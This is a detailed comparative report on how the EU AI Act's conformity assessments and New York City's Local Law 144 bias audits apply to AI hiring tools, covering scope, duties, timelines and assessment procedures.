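# Conformity assessment and auditing of AI: the European Union, New York and other jurisdictions compared

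## What conformity assessments and audits are, and how two laws came to require them

Conformity assessments and audits check a product, a system or an organisation against set criteria, and someone takes responsibility for the result. Two laws have made such checks compulsory for AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to put them through a conformity assessment before they reach the market. New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed on 10 November 2021, bars employers from using automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for unequal outcomes within the past year. Much of the difference between the two laws arises because the European rules grew out of product safety law and the city's out of employment discrimination law.

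New York City has enforced its hiring law since July 2023. The EU's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring start to apply only on 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. In this field, "New York" can mean either the city's hiring law or a separate state law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), which does not cover hiring.

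### The terms, on one example

Suppose a vendor builds and sells a tool that scores job applications, and an employer uses it to show recruiters the highest-scoring ones first. Under the definitions in *Article 3*, from the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, the vendor is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer".

Since 2008, EU law has defined conformity assessment as showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) starts from that general definition. The AI Act's own definition covers only the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Before first selling the ranking tool, the vendor would show that it had met each of these requirements, for example that the training data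 suited the purpose and that a recruiter could overrule a score. A tool that fails cannot legally go on the market.

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes an audit roughly as a structured examination that compares past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms. The word comes from the Latin for a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to official examinations of spoken accounts. Its modern business sense dates from 1844, when a British statute required company directors to give their investors audited financial statements. An auditor of the ranking tool might compare a year's scores for men and women, or review the vendor's records of how it built the tool. Either way, the auditor writes a report, which need not contain a pass or a fail. An audit can also be part of a conformity assessment.

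Certification is a narrower process in which an outside body states in writing that the tool, or the vendor's way of running its business, meets a given standard. Accreditation is a check on the certifier. Each EU member state assigns this job to a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors private assessors but never examines the ranking tool itself.

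An impact assessment considers in advance how a system could affect people. Before using the tool, the employer would ask which applicants it could harm, how badly, and what they could do about it. The AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, allows them to reuse parts of the assessments they already do under data protection law.

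People in the field use these words loosely. Mökander reports widespread concern about the confusion and warns that, without a shared meaning, claims that an AI system has passed an audit are hard to verify. Customers learn little from a vendor's claim that its ranking tool was "audited" unless they know who audited it, what the auditor examined, and which criteria the auditor used.

### Who looks, and at what

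In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own tool. In a second-party assessment, the employer, which has an interest as a buyer, tests the tool before signing a contract. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both checks it. Neither law relies on second-party assessment.

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) points out that external auditors reduce the temptation to report flattering results, but have limited influence on how a company designs its systems because they see little of its internal processes. Internal auditors can intervene while a system is still being designed, but there is a greater risk that they will collude with the colleagues they are checking.

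The two laws differ on who must assess the ranking tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, vendors of hiring tools must follow "internal control", a procedure in which they assess their own systems without an outside body. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, but the audit covers only one question, while the European self-assessment covers a long list of requirements.

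They also examine different things. An assessor can examine the system's behaviour (what it does with applications), its documentation (what the vendor has written about the tool's purpose, data, design choices and tests), or the organisation's management (whether the vendor has working procedures for testing, keeping records and dealing with faults). Internal control mainly covers documentation and management. Under *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. An outside assessor under the Act's other procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, starts with the same two objects. The city's bias audit examines behaviour directly and need not cover documentation or management.

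A good result on one object does not guarantee a good result on the others. A vendor with faultless documentation may still sell a tool that scores women lower than equally qualified men, and a tool that treated all groups alike last year may come from a firm that cannot tell that its latest update has changed this. Mökander similarly divides the research into technology-oriented audits, which examine outputs, and process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's management. He finds that researchers in the two groups seldom talk to each other, and argues that a workable procedure needs both kinds of audit.

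### The European line: AI as a product

The AI Act belongs to a family of EU product laws known as the New Legislative Framework. The framework's basic division of labour dates from 1985, and a package of legislation in 2008 gave it its present form. In the case of toys, the law sets general "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not choke a child. European standards bodies then write the technical detail, such as the size of loose parts and how to test for them. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to have met the requirement that the standard covers. The manufacturer carries out the assessment procedure required for its type of product, signs a declaration of conformity, and puts the CE mark on the toy. It may then sell the toy anywhere in the EU, and national market surveillance authorities can check it later.

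Under the AI Act, the CE mark is the provider's own indication that a system conforms, though it is easy to misread as an official seal. Whether an outside body has also checked the system depends on the assessment procedure. The 2008 template offers eight procedures, called "modules" and lettered A to H, which set how much of the assessment the manufacturer does alone and how much an outside body does.

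According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Commission modelled the AI Act on existing product assessments for a practical reason. Its early white papers recognised that AI would end up inside machines, toys and medical devices that already had to be assessed, and it did not want manufacturers to go through two assessments. Using the same template allowed the new requirements to fit into the old procedures. But the Act also covers uses that had no product procedure, among them hiring, education and law enforcement, where the main worry is about people's rights. Writing a standard for whether a ranking tool respects the right not to suffer discrimination is much harder than designing a test for loose parts on a toy.

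Jacobs and colleagues also criticize how the Act classifies AI in regulated products. An AI component in such a product counts as high-risk only if the older product law already requires outside assessment of that product, so the classification reflects the hazards that earlier legislators had in mind and can miss those specific to AI. All four write in their own name but work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a professional stake in outside assessment. Their point about classification still follows from the text of the Act.

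The Act's stated aims fit these origins. The opening recital of the Digital Omnibus lists them as a better-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The main legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market. The assessment protects people, and it also lets a company sell in every member state under one set of rules.

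### The New York line: AI as a selection procedure

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

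*DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, by the law firm Hinckley Allen, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice produces unequal results. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. Four federal agencies agreed on a measure for the first step in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978. The share of each group that gets through is divided by the share for the most successful group, and any result (the impact ratio) below four fifths is examined closely.

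The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a yearly bias audit of the AI tools that employers use to assess candidates. It defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, which must at least test the tool for disparate impact on the groups that large employers report in the EEO-1, a federal workforce report. Those groups are based on race, ethnicity and sex, so the audit does not have to cover age or disability. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New York City's Groundbreaking New Law Will Require Audits of AI* (2021), called it the first law in the United States to require employers to audit such tools.

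The council left out the other two steps, so the ordinance doesn't require an employer to show that the ranking tool predicts good work or to look for a fairer one. It also sets no pass mark. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows women getting through at half the rate of men can publish that figure and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants keep whatever right to sue they had under other laws. The ordinance has no statement of purpose, but its duties make it fairly clear that the aim is to expose unequal outcomes in hiring and leave others to act on them.

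The term "bias audit" also has roots in the "audit studies" of discrimination that social scientists have run since the 1950s. In one that Mökander describes, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding names on similar résumés. Researchers usually ran such studies to expose an injustice, whereas commercial auditors exist to "produce comfort", a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Under Local Law 144, the employer or its vendor hires a commercial auditor to look for discrimination, as the researchers did.

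The federal government has meanwhile moved to withdraw rules that underlie the city's law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised in June that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, voted two to one to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, as TrustList reported in *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Title VII itself still imposes liability for disparate impact. The same day, the commission voted to stop collecting the workforce reports, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The second vote may matter more in New York, because the ordinance refers to the federal reporting rule instead of listing groups itself. It is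 unclear whether the old categories will still apply under city law once that rule is gone.

### Is the AI Act an auditing law?

The AI Act uses the word "audit" in only a few places, mostly in its annexes. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2021, when the Act was still a Commission proposal, that it amounted to a Europe-wide system of AI auditing "in other words". They treated internal control as an internal audit, assessment by a notified body (an outside organisation designated by a member state) as an external audit, and post-market monitoring, in which providers track how their systems perform after sale, as continuous auditing. This let them compare the proposal with what was already known about why audits fail.

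The paper is still a useful guide to the Act, with two corrections. First, it describes a choice between internal control and a notified body for providers of all stand-alone systems (those that are not part of a regulated product). Only providers of biometric systems have that choice, and this was already so in the proposal. Second, internal control is a rather odd kind of audit, because it ends in a declaration that authorities can ask to see, while the public gets no report of what the provider found. New York City's much more limited audit does end in a published result.

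Lawmakers addressed some of the paper's criticisms before adopting the final text in 2024. Mökander and colleagues had objected that no data set could be "free of errors", as the proposal required. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". They had also found the definition of AI too broad, because it relied on a list of techniques that included ordinary statistics. The Act dropped the list, and its definition depends on whether a machine-based system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. They had complained that it was unclear how long providers must keep a system's logs, and the Act sets a minimum of six months.

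Other changes went beyond the paper. Parliament and the member states added the impact assessment for deployers, a chapter on general-purpose models, and an exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as a tool that performs only a narrow procedural task. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus added the provider's quality management system to what assessors examine in regulated products.

Mökander and colleagues objected most strongly that most high-risk systems would be checked only by their own makers. The Act still requires only the maker's own checks for hiring tools. They also warned that definitions of fairness can be incompatible, so that a provider satisfying one will fail another, and they wanted regulators to give guidance on which should take priority. The Act still does not set a priority. An audit of fairness needs a benchmark, and the EU has left that to the standards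 bodies, which by October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

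## Which AI systems must be assessed, by whom and when

Coverage under the AI Act depends on what a provider intends its system for, while coverage under Local Law 144 depends on what an employer does with the output. The vendor of a ranking tool can therefore work out whether the AI Act applies before selling the tool. It can't do the same for Local Law 144, because some employers may use the tool in a way that triggers the law and others may not. This difference largely explains who carries the duties under each law and how firms avoid them.

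### Products and listed uses in the EU

Article 6 of the AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI in products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the system must be a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that the law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

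The July 2026 amendments narrowed both conditions. A component now counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count. In a lift, a program that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would normally qualify, while one that shortens waiting times would not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone. The second condition no longer covers products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

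The European Union also exempted machinery from the direct application of the Act's high-risk requirements. An AI safety function in a factory robot will instead have to meet equivalent requirements in the machinery rules. The Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

The second route, through Annex III, covers hiring. The annex names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves one of the specific uses listed there. Only the Commission can change the list, by a delegated act. The employment uses include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, making decisions on promotion and dismissal, monitoring staff, and allocating tasks according to people's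 behaviour or traits.

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends largely on how the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Read literally, that could cover many chatbots sold to businesses.

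The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them and published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

### The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk

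A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still avoid high-risk status through Article 6(3), if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Four kinds of task qualify, and a system needs to match only one:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of something a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
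- preparing for an assessment covered by Annex III.

The European Commission would exempt some hiring tools from the high-risk category, such as one that checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and one that schedules interviews. It would also exempt a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications supplied by a recruiter. A tool that chooses the qualifications for the job description itself is high-risk, because that choice affects who can get the job.

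Similar recruitment tools can be classified differently. A tool that organises incoming CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, but one that searches CV databases using the recruiter's own criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist is high-risk. Many recruitment products do both and are therefore unlikely to be exempt. The Commission assesses connected modules as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, so a vendor cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a ranking tool into small procedural parts.

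An AI system that profiles people cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). In EU data protection law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. Scoring job applicants is profiling, so the vendor of a ranking tool cannot claim the exemption, however small a role it gives the score. The rule also covers profiling of recruiters. The Commission would exempt a program that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring, but not one that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

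The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority has to approve the decision in advance. Before selling the system, the provider must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, overrule the decision, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### What counts as an automated employment decision tool in New York City

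Local Law 144 applies to an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* gives the statutory wording. A tool qualifies if it derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, it issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion.

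The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has interpreted these phrases. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, limits the law to methods that identify the inputs and their relative importance in order to make a prediction or classification more accurate. The law would not cover a spreadsheet that awards five points per year of experience if a manager chose that number by judgment. It also would not cover software that only converts a CV from one format to another or transcribes an interview, since the rules do not treat the result as a simplified output.

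Most disputes about coverage turn on "substantially assist or replace". Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer meets this test in only three situations:

- it relies solely on the output and considers nothing else;
- it uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

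This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words, under which a score that saves recruiters half their reading would substantially assist them. The weighting test also produces odd results. The law does not apply if an employer gives a tool's score 45% of the weight and an interview 55%, but it does apply if the employer gives the score 30% and divides the rest among four other criteria, each weighted at 20% or less, even though the score now matters less.

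DCWP reached this wording over three rounds. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the department first proposed rules in September 2022 and revised them that December after a public hearing. The December text, DCWP's *Proposed Rule Amendments*, already contained the sole-reliance test. The final version, of April 2023, kept that approach to "substantially assist or replace" but widened the range of techniques that count. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the AEDT definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They found nineteen published audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). That low count fits their conclusion, but it could also mean that employers were ignoring the law.

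New York City's law applies to an employer that uses a tool to screen applicants in the first round, even if people make every later decision. But the person screened must have applied for a specific position or be an employee being considered for promotion. According to DCWP, an employer that uses a tool to scan a bank of CVs or to invite people to apply needs no audit. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classifies tools for finding candidates and targeting job advertisements as high-risk.

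The law also requires a link to New York City. An employer is covered only if the job is based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is fully remote but associated with such an office. An employment agency is covered if it is in the city or if the job meets either test. When an employer does the hiring, the recruiter's location does not matter.

### Who carries the duty

The AI Act puts the main burden on the provider, wherever it is based. A provider outside the EU must comply if it places its system on the EU market, or if people in the EU use the system's output. It must also appoint a representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there. The provider carries out the conformity assessment once for all customers of that system.

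An employer that deploys the tool has fewer duties than the vendor. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how the tool works, keep its logs, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to make or assist decisions about them. It does not have to repeat the vendor's assessment.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Few private employers will therefore have to carry one out, even if they use the same hiring tool as a public body. A public hospital that uses AI to rank applicants for nursing posts would have to set out the possible harms to applicants, how long it will use the tool and who will oversee it, and then notify the market surveillance authority of the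 results.

A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. A deployer can easily do the last of these unintentionally. For example, an employer that sets up a vendor's general chatbot to rank CVs takes on the provider's duties, including conformity assessment, even if the vendor has clearly ruled out use in hiring. The original vendor must normally help with documentation, known limitations and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, however, a vendor owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the employer would have to assess a system whose construction it cannot inspect.

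New York City puts the whole duty on the employer or employment agency. DCWP states that the vendor is not responsible for a bias audit of its tool. The vendor may hire an independent auditor and collect data from its customers, and vendors often do, since one audit can serve many customers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other firms' data only if it contributed its own data to the audit or is using the tool for the first time. If the vendor's audit is out of date, the employer has broken the law, not the vendor.

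There are reasons to assign the duty to the vendor and reasons to assign it to the employer. The vendor can change the design, and most employers could not judge a model's training data if they saw it. But a tool's effect on women or ethnic minorities also depends on who applies and where the employer sets the cut-off, and a vendor may know neither. Because the New York definition depends on how the employer uses the tool, it would be hard to put that duty on anyone else.

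### When the assessment is due

The European assessment takes place before a system first reaches the market. Providers that assess their own systems do not have to repeat it every year, but they must repeat it after a "substantial modification", a change that they did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A vendor whose ranking tool keeps learning can therefore avoid a new assessment at each model update by setting out the expected changes in advance.

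New York City's one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, and changing the tool does not make the next audit due sooner. If a vendor retrained its model a week after the audit, an employer could keep relying on the old figures for most of a year. In the EU, a tool that never changes may go a decade without a new conformity assessment, even if the applicants it scores change greatly. The provider must still monitor the tool, and careful monitoring reduces the problem.

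The Digital Omnibus now sets the EU's starting dates. It moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, largely because standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June and the Council had followed on 29 June, which may be why commentaries give different adoption dates.

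The Act will apply to systems already on the market when the rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. Once a provider has lawfully supplied a single unit of a given type and model, it can keep selling units of the same design without any assessment. A vendor that makes its first EU sale on 1 December 2027 could in principle sell an unchanged product indefinitely, and its customers would also be free of the deployer duties. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

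How much this matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. The article refers to "significant changes in their designs", while under the explanatory recital the reprieve lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged". Hiring software is updated often. Correcting a typing error in a menu presumably leaves the reprieve intact, and replacing the underlying language model presumably ends it, but many possible updates fall between these two. Vendors have an incentive to get products onto the market before the deadline and then describe every update as minor.

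### One ranking tool, in Paris and in Manhattan

A hypothetical vendor in Toronto sells a CV-ranking tool to a private company with offices in Paris and Manhattan. The vendor first sells the tool in the EU in 2028, so the reprieve does not apply. In both offices, recruiters open the twenty highest-ranked files and reject everyone else.

For the Paris vacancies, the EU rules apply to the vendor wherever it is based, because it is placing the tool on the EU market. Ranking applicants is a listed use, and the tool cannot qualify for the exemption because it profiles people. The vendor must therefore carry out the conformity assessment before the sale. The company has the deployer's duties, but it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment only if it provides public services.

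New York City's law applies to the Manhattan vacancies because the ranking is the only reason for rejecting everyone below twentieth place. The company is responsible for the audit, the published summary and the notice to applicants who live in the city, and the vendor has no obligations to the city. An applicant who lives in New Jersey has no right to that notice, although the audit requirement still applies to the job.

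Both laws can also apply to the same vacancy. If the Paris office runs the tool to fill a Manhattan job, both apply because the company is a deployer established in the EU and the job is in New York City. If Manhattan staff run it to fill a Paris job, the AI Act applies because the company uses the output in the EU, but Local Law 144 does not.

If a recruiter reads every file, the tool's status under the AI Act does not change. The European Commission says explicitly that human involvement has no effect on whether an intended use falls under Annex III. In a nearly identical example, it treats a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can review and override its results. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if providing that oversight exempted a system from the Act. In New York City, whether the tool is covered depends on what the recruiter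 does with the ranking.

| How the company uses the tool | Paris vacancy | Manhattan vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters open only the top twenty files | High-risk | Audit required |
| A recruiter reads every file, and the ranking outweighs every other criterion | High-risk | Audit required |
| A recruiter reads every file, and the ranking weighs no more than experience | High-risk | No audit, unless the ranking overrules the recruiter |
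| The vendor removes the ranking, and the tool only files CVs in a searchable database | Exempt, if the vendor documents and registers it | No audit |

The third row is the difficult case because a recruiter who starts at the top of a ranked list may read the first files more patiently than the last, and may not know how much the ranking affected the outcome. The company can still record that the ranking is given no more weight than experience and conclude that it needs no audit.

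### Letting firms classify themselves

Both laws let the firm that would pay for an assessment decide initially whether it needs one. This is defensible, because a public office that had to clear every interview scheduler and document sorter before sale would spend most of its time on harmless software. Providers also know better than any official what they built a system to do. Companies routinely decide for themselves whether a law covers them, and face penalties if they get it wrong. The European Commission defends the Article 6(3) exemption as keeping the rules proportionate to each case. In New York, a narrow definition spares employers the cost of a yearly audit when a score plays a small part in a decision, and gives them a reason to keep people involved.

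These arguments depend on someone being able to find firms that misclassify themselves. That is difficult in New York City, because an employer that decides its tool is not an AEDT reports this to no one. From outside, it looks the same as an employer that uses no such tool, or one that is breaking the law. Whether a tool counts as an AEDT also depends on how much weight recruiters give its score, which an inspector could hardly reconstruct a year later.

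The EU's arrangement is better on this point because a provider that claims the exemption must leave a record. However, the 2026 amendments shortened the public part of that record by removing two items from the registration form, including the short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. A rival vendor or a trade union can still see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but only an authority can demand the reasoning.

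A provider can also avoid assessment by maintaining that its product was never intended for hiring and so falls outside Annex III. It then does not have to register the product in the database, as it would if it accepted that the system was within Annex III and claimed the exemption. An authority would have to find the product some other way, for example through a complaint or its advertising, and compare the provider's claim with the way it sells the tool.

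## How an EU conformity assessment is carried out

A provider that accepts that its system is high-risk has to show, before the first sale, that the system meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and that its organisation meets Article 17. Most providers of Annex III systems check compliance themselves, but providers of biometric systems often need a notified body. Manufacturers of regulated products use the procedure that already applies to the product.

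### What the provider has to show

Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and the software company OneTrust, list seven requirements for the system:

- risk management (Article 9);
- data and data governance (Article 10);
- technical documentation (Article 11);
- automatic logging of events (Article 12);
- transparency towards deployers (Article 13);
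- human oversight (Article 14);
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The provider must manage risk throughout the system's life. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, it must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It should remove risks by design where it can, control those it cannot remove, and tell deployers about the rest. Before the sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify who decides this.

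Under Article 10, the data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and must take account of the place and setting where deployers will use the system. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. That may require data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law restricts. The Act allows providers to use such data for this purpose only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not earlier.

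The system must also be designed for human oversight. A person must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The system should help that person stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the provider has to state the level in the instructions for use. A single figure would make little sense because the Act covers uses as different as exam grading, water supply and border control. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A provider without a standard to follow chooses its own metric and threshold and explains the choice in its technical documentation.

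The provider's technical documentation is the main evidence in every assessment. It covers, among other things, what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, how the provider manages risks, and how it will monitor the system after sale. It must include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, such as design, testing, data management, changes to the AI system and the responsibilities of managers. The Act's definition of conformity assessment covers only the requirements for the AI system itself, but all three procedures also include a check of quality management.

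### Internal control

Providers of all Annex III systems other than biometric ones must use internal control. Annex VI describes it in a few lines. The provider

1. verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements;
3. verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plans for monitoring, are consistent with that documentation.

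The provider supplies the evidence, makes the decision and signs the resulting declaration. Nobody outside the firm sees the technical documentation unless an authority asks for it. Annex VI does not require the reviewers to be different people from the developers, although a sensible firm would separate them. It also does not require new tests, because the provider should already have tested the system under Article 9. Comparing the documentation with what the developers actually did is probably the most useful of the three checks, since a firm can document tests that its engineers never ran.

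### Assessment by a notified body

Annex III lists three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. A provider of one of these may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, "common specifications", which the Commission can write when suitable standards are missing. Article 43(1) makes a notified body compulsory in four situations:

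- there are no harmonised standards and no common specifications;
- there is a harmonised standard, but the provider has not applied it or has applied only part of it;
- there are common specifications in place of standards, but the provider has not applied them;
- the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

A biometric provider cannot yet choose internal control, because the one existing harmonised standard covers only quality management. It may be able to do so once the remaining standards appear.

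According to Jacobs and colleagues, the procedure in Annex VII largely mirrors module H1 of the EU's 2008 template for product laws. The provider submits one application for its quality management system, listing every AI system developed under it, and another for the technical documentation of the particular system. In both, the provider declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to seek out a more lenient body.

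The notified body first examines the documents. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of checking have failed, and only on a reasoned request.

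If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons, and the provider can appeal. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management, with access to the premises where the provider develops its systems, and may retest certified systems.

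### Regulated products

A manufacturer whose lift or medical device contains high-risk AI follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product. For most products this is one of the lettered modules, but the two medical device regulations have their own procedures, as Jacobs and colleagues explain. Either way, the assessment must now also cover the AI requirements. The AI Act adds parts of Annex VII, including access to data and models, the power to demand tests, and the duty to retrain after a failure caused by training data.

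In the original Act, these additions concerned only the technical documentation. The European Union's July 2026 amendments added the Annex VII rules on approving the provider's quality management system and auditing it afterwards. This gives the assessor much more work, although the preamble calls it a "technical correction".

Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. The amended article adds that no manufacturer has to use an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. These two rules are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing, because a manufacturer that could otherwise assess its own product cannot meet the first rule's condition.

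A regulated product can also have a use listed in Annex III. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency has a listed use and may also be a medical device. Since July 2026, the product procedure takes precedence in such cases. If medical device law requires a notified body for that software, the provider cannot rely on internal control.

| | Internal control | Notified body (Annex VII) | Regulated product |
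|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Annex III systems other than biometrics | Biometric systems, unless the provider can and does choose internal control | High-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices |
| Evidence | Provider's documentation and quality management system | The same, plus data, further tests and, as a last resort, the model | The product file, plus the AI evidence |
| Who decides | Provider | Notified body | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |
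| Result | Declaration of conformity | Certificate, then declaration | The product's usual certificate, if any, then one declaration for all the laws |
| Who first judges later changes | Provider | Notified body | Depends on the product law |

### Declaration, CE mark, registration and certificates

All three procedures end with an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider identifies the system, states that it meets the Act, and lists any harmonised standards or common specifications it relied on. A named person signs it and gives their function in the company. The provider must update the declaration as needed and keep it available to authorities, with the technical documentation, for ten years after the system goes on the market.

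The provider then adds the CE mark. Software sold online can carry a digital mark, as long as users can easily find it in the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who knows the rule can tell an outside assessment from a self-assessment.

Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. Most entries are public. They include the system's intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use. The public can therefore see the accuracy that the provider claims, but not the test reports. The instructions must also give performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which gives the provider considerable discretion to omit it. Critical infrastructure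 systems are registered in national registers instead.

Certificates under Annex VII last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in products. A notified body can renew them after a re-assessment and can suspend or withdraw them if a system stops meeting the requirements. A declaration made under internal control has no expiry date.

Whichever of the three procedures applies, a system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, even if the provider has stopped selling it and only an existing customer will use the new version. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a full re-assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a full re-assessment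 is needed.

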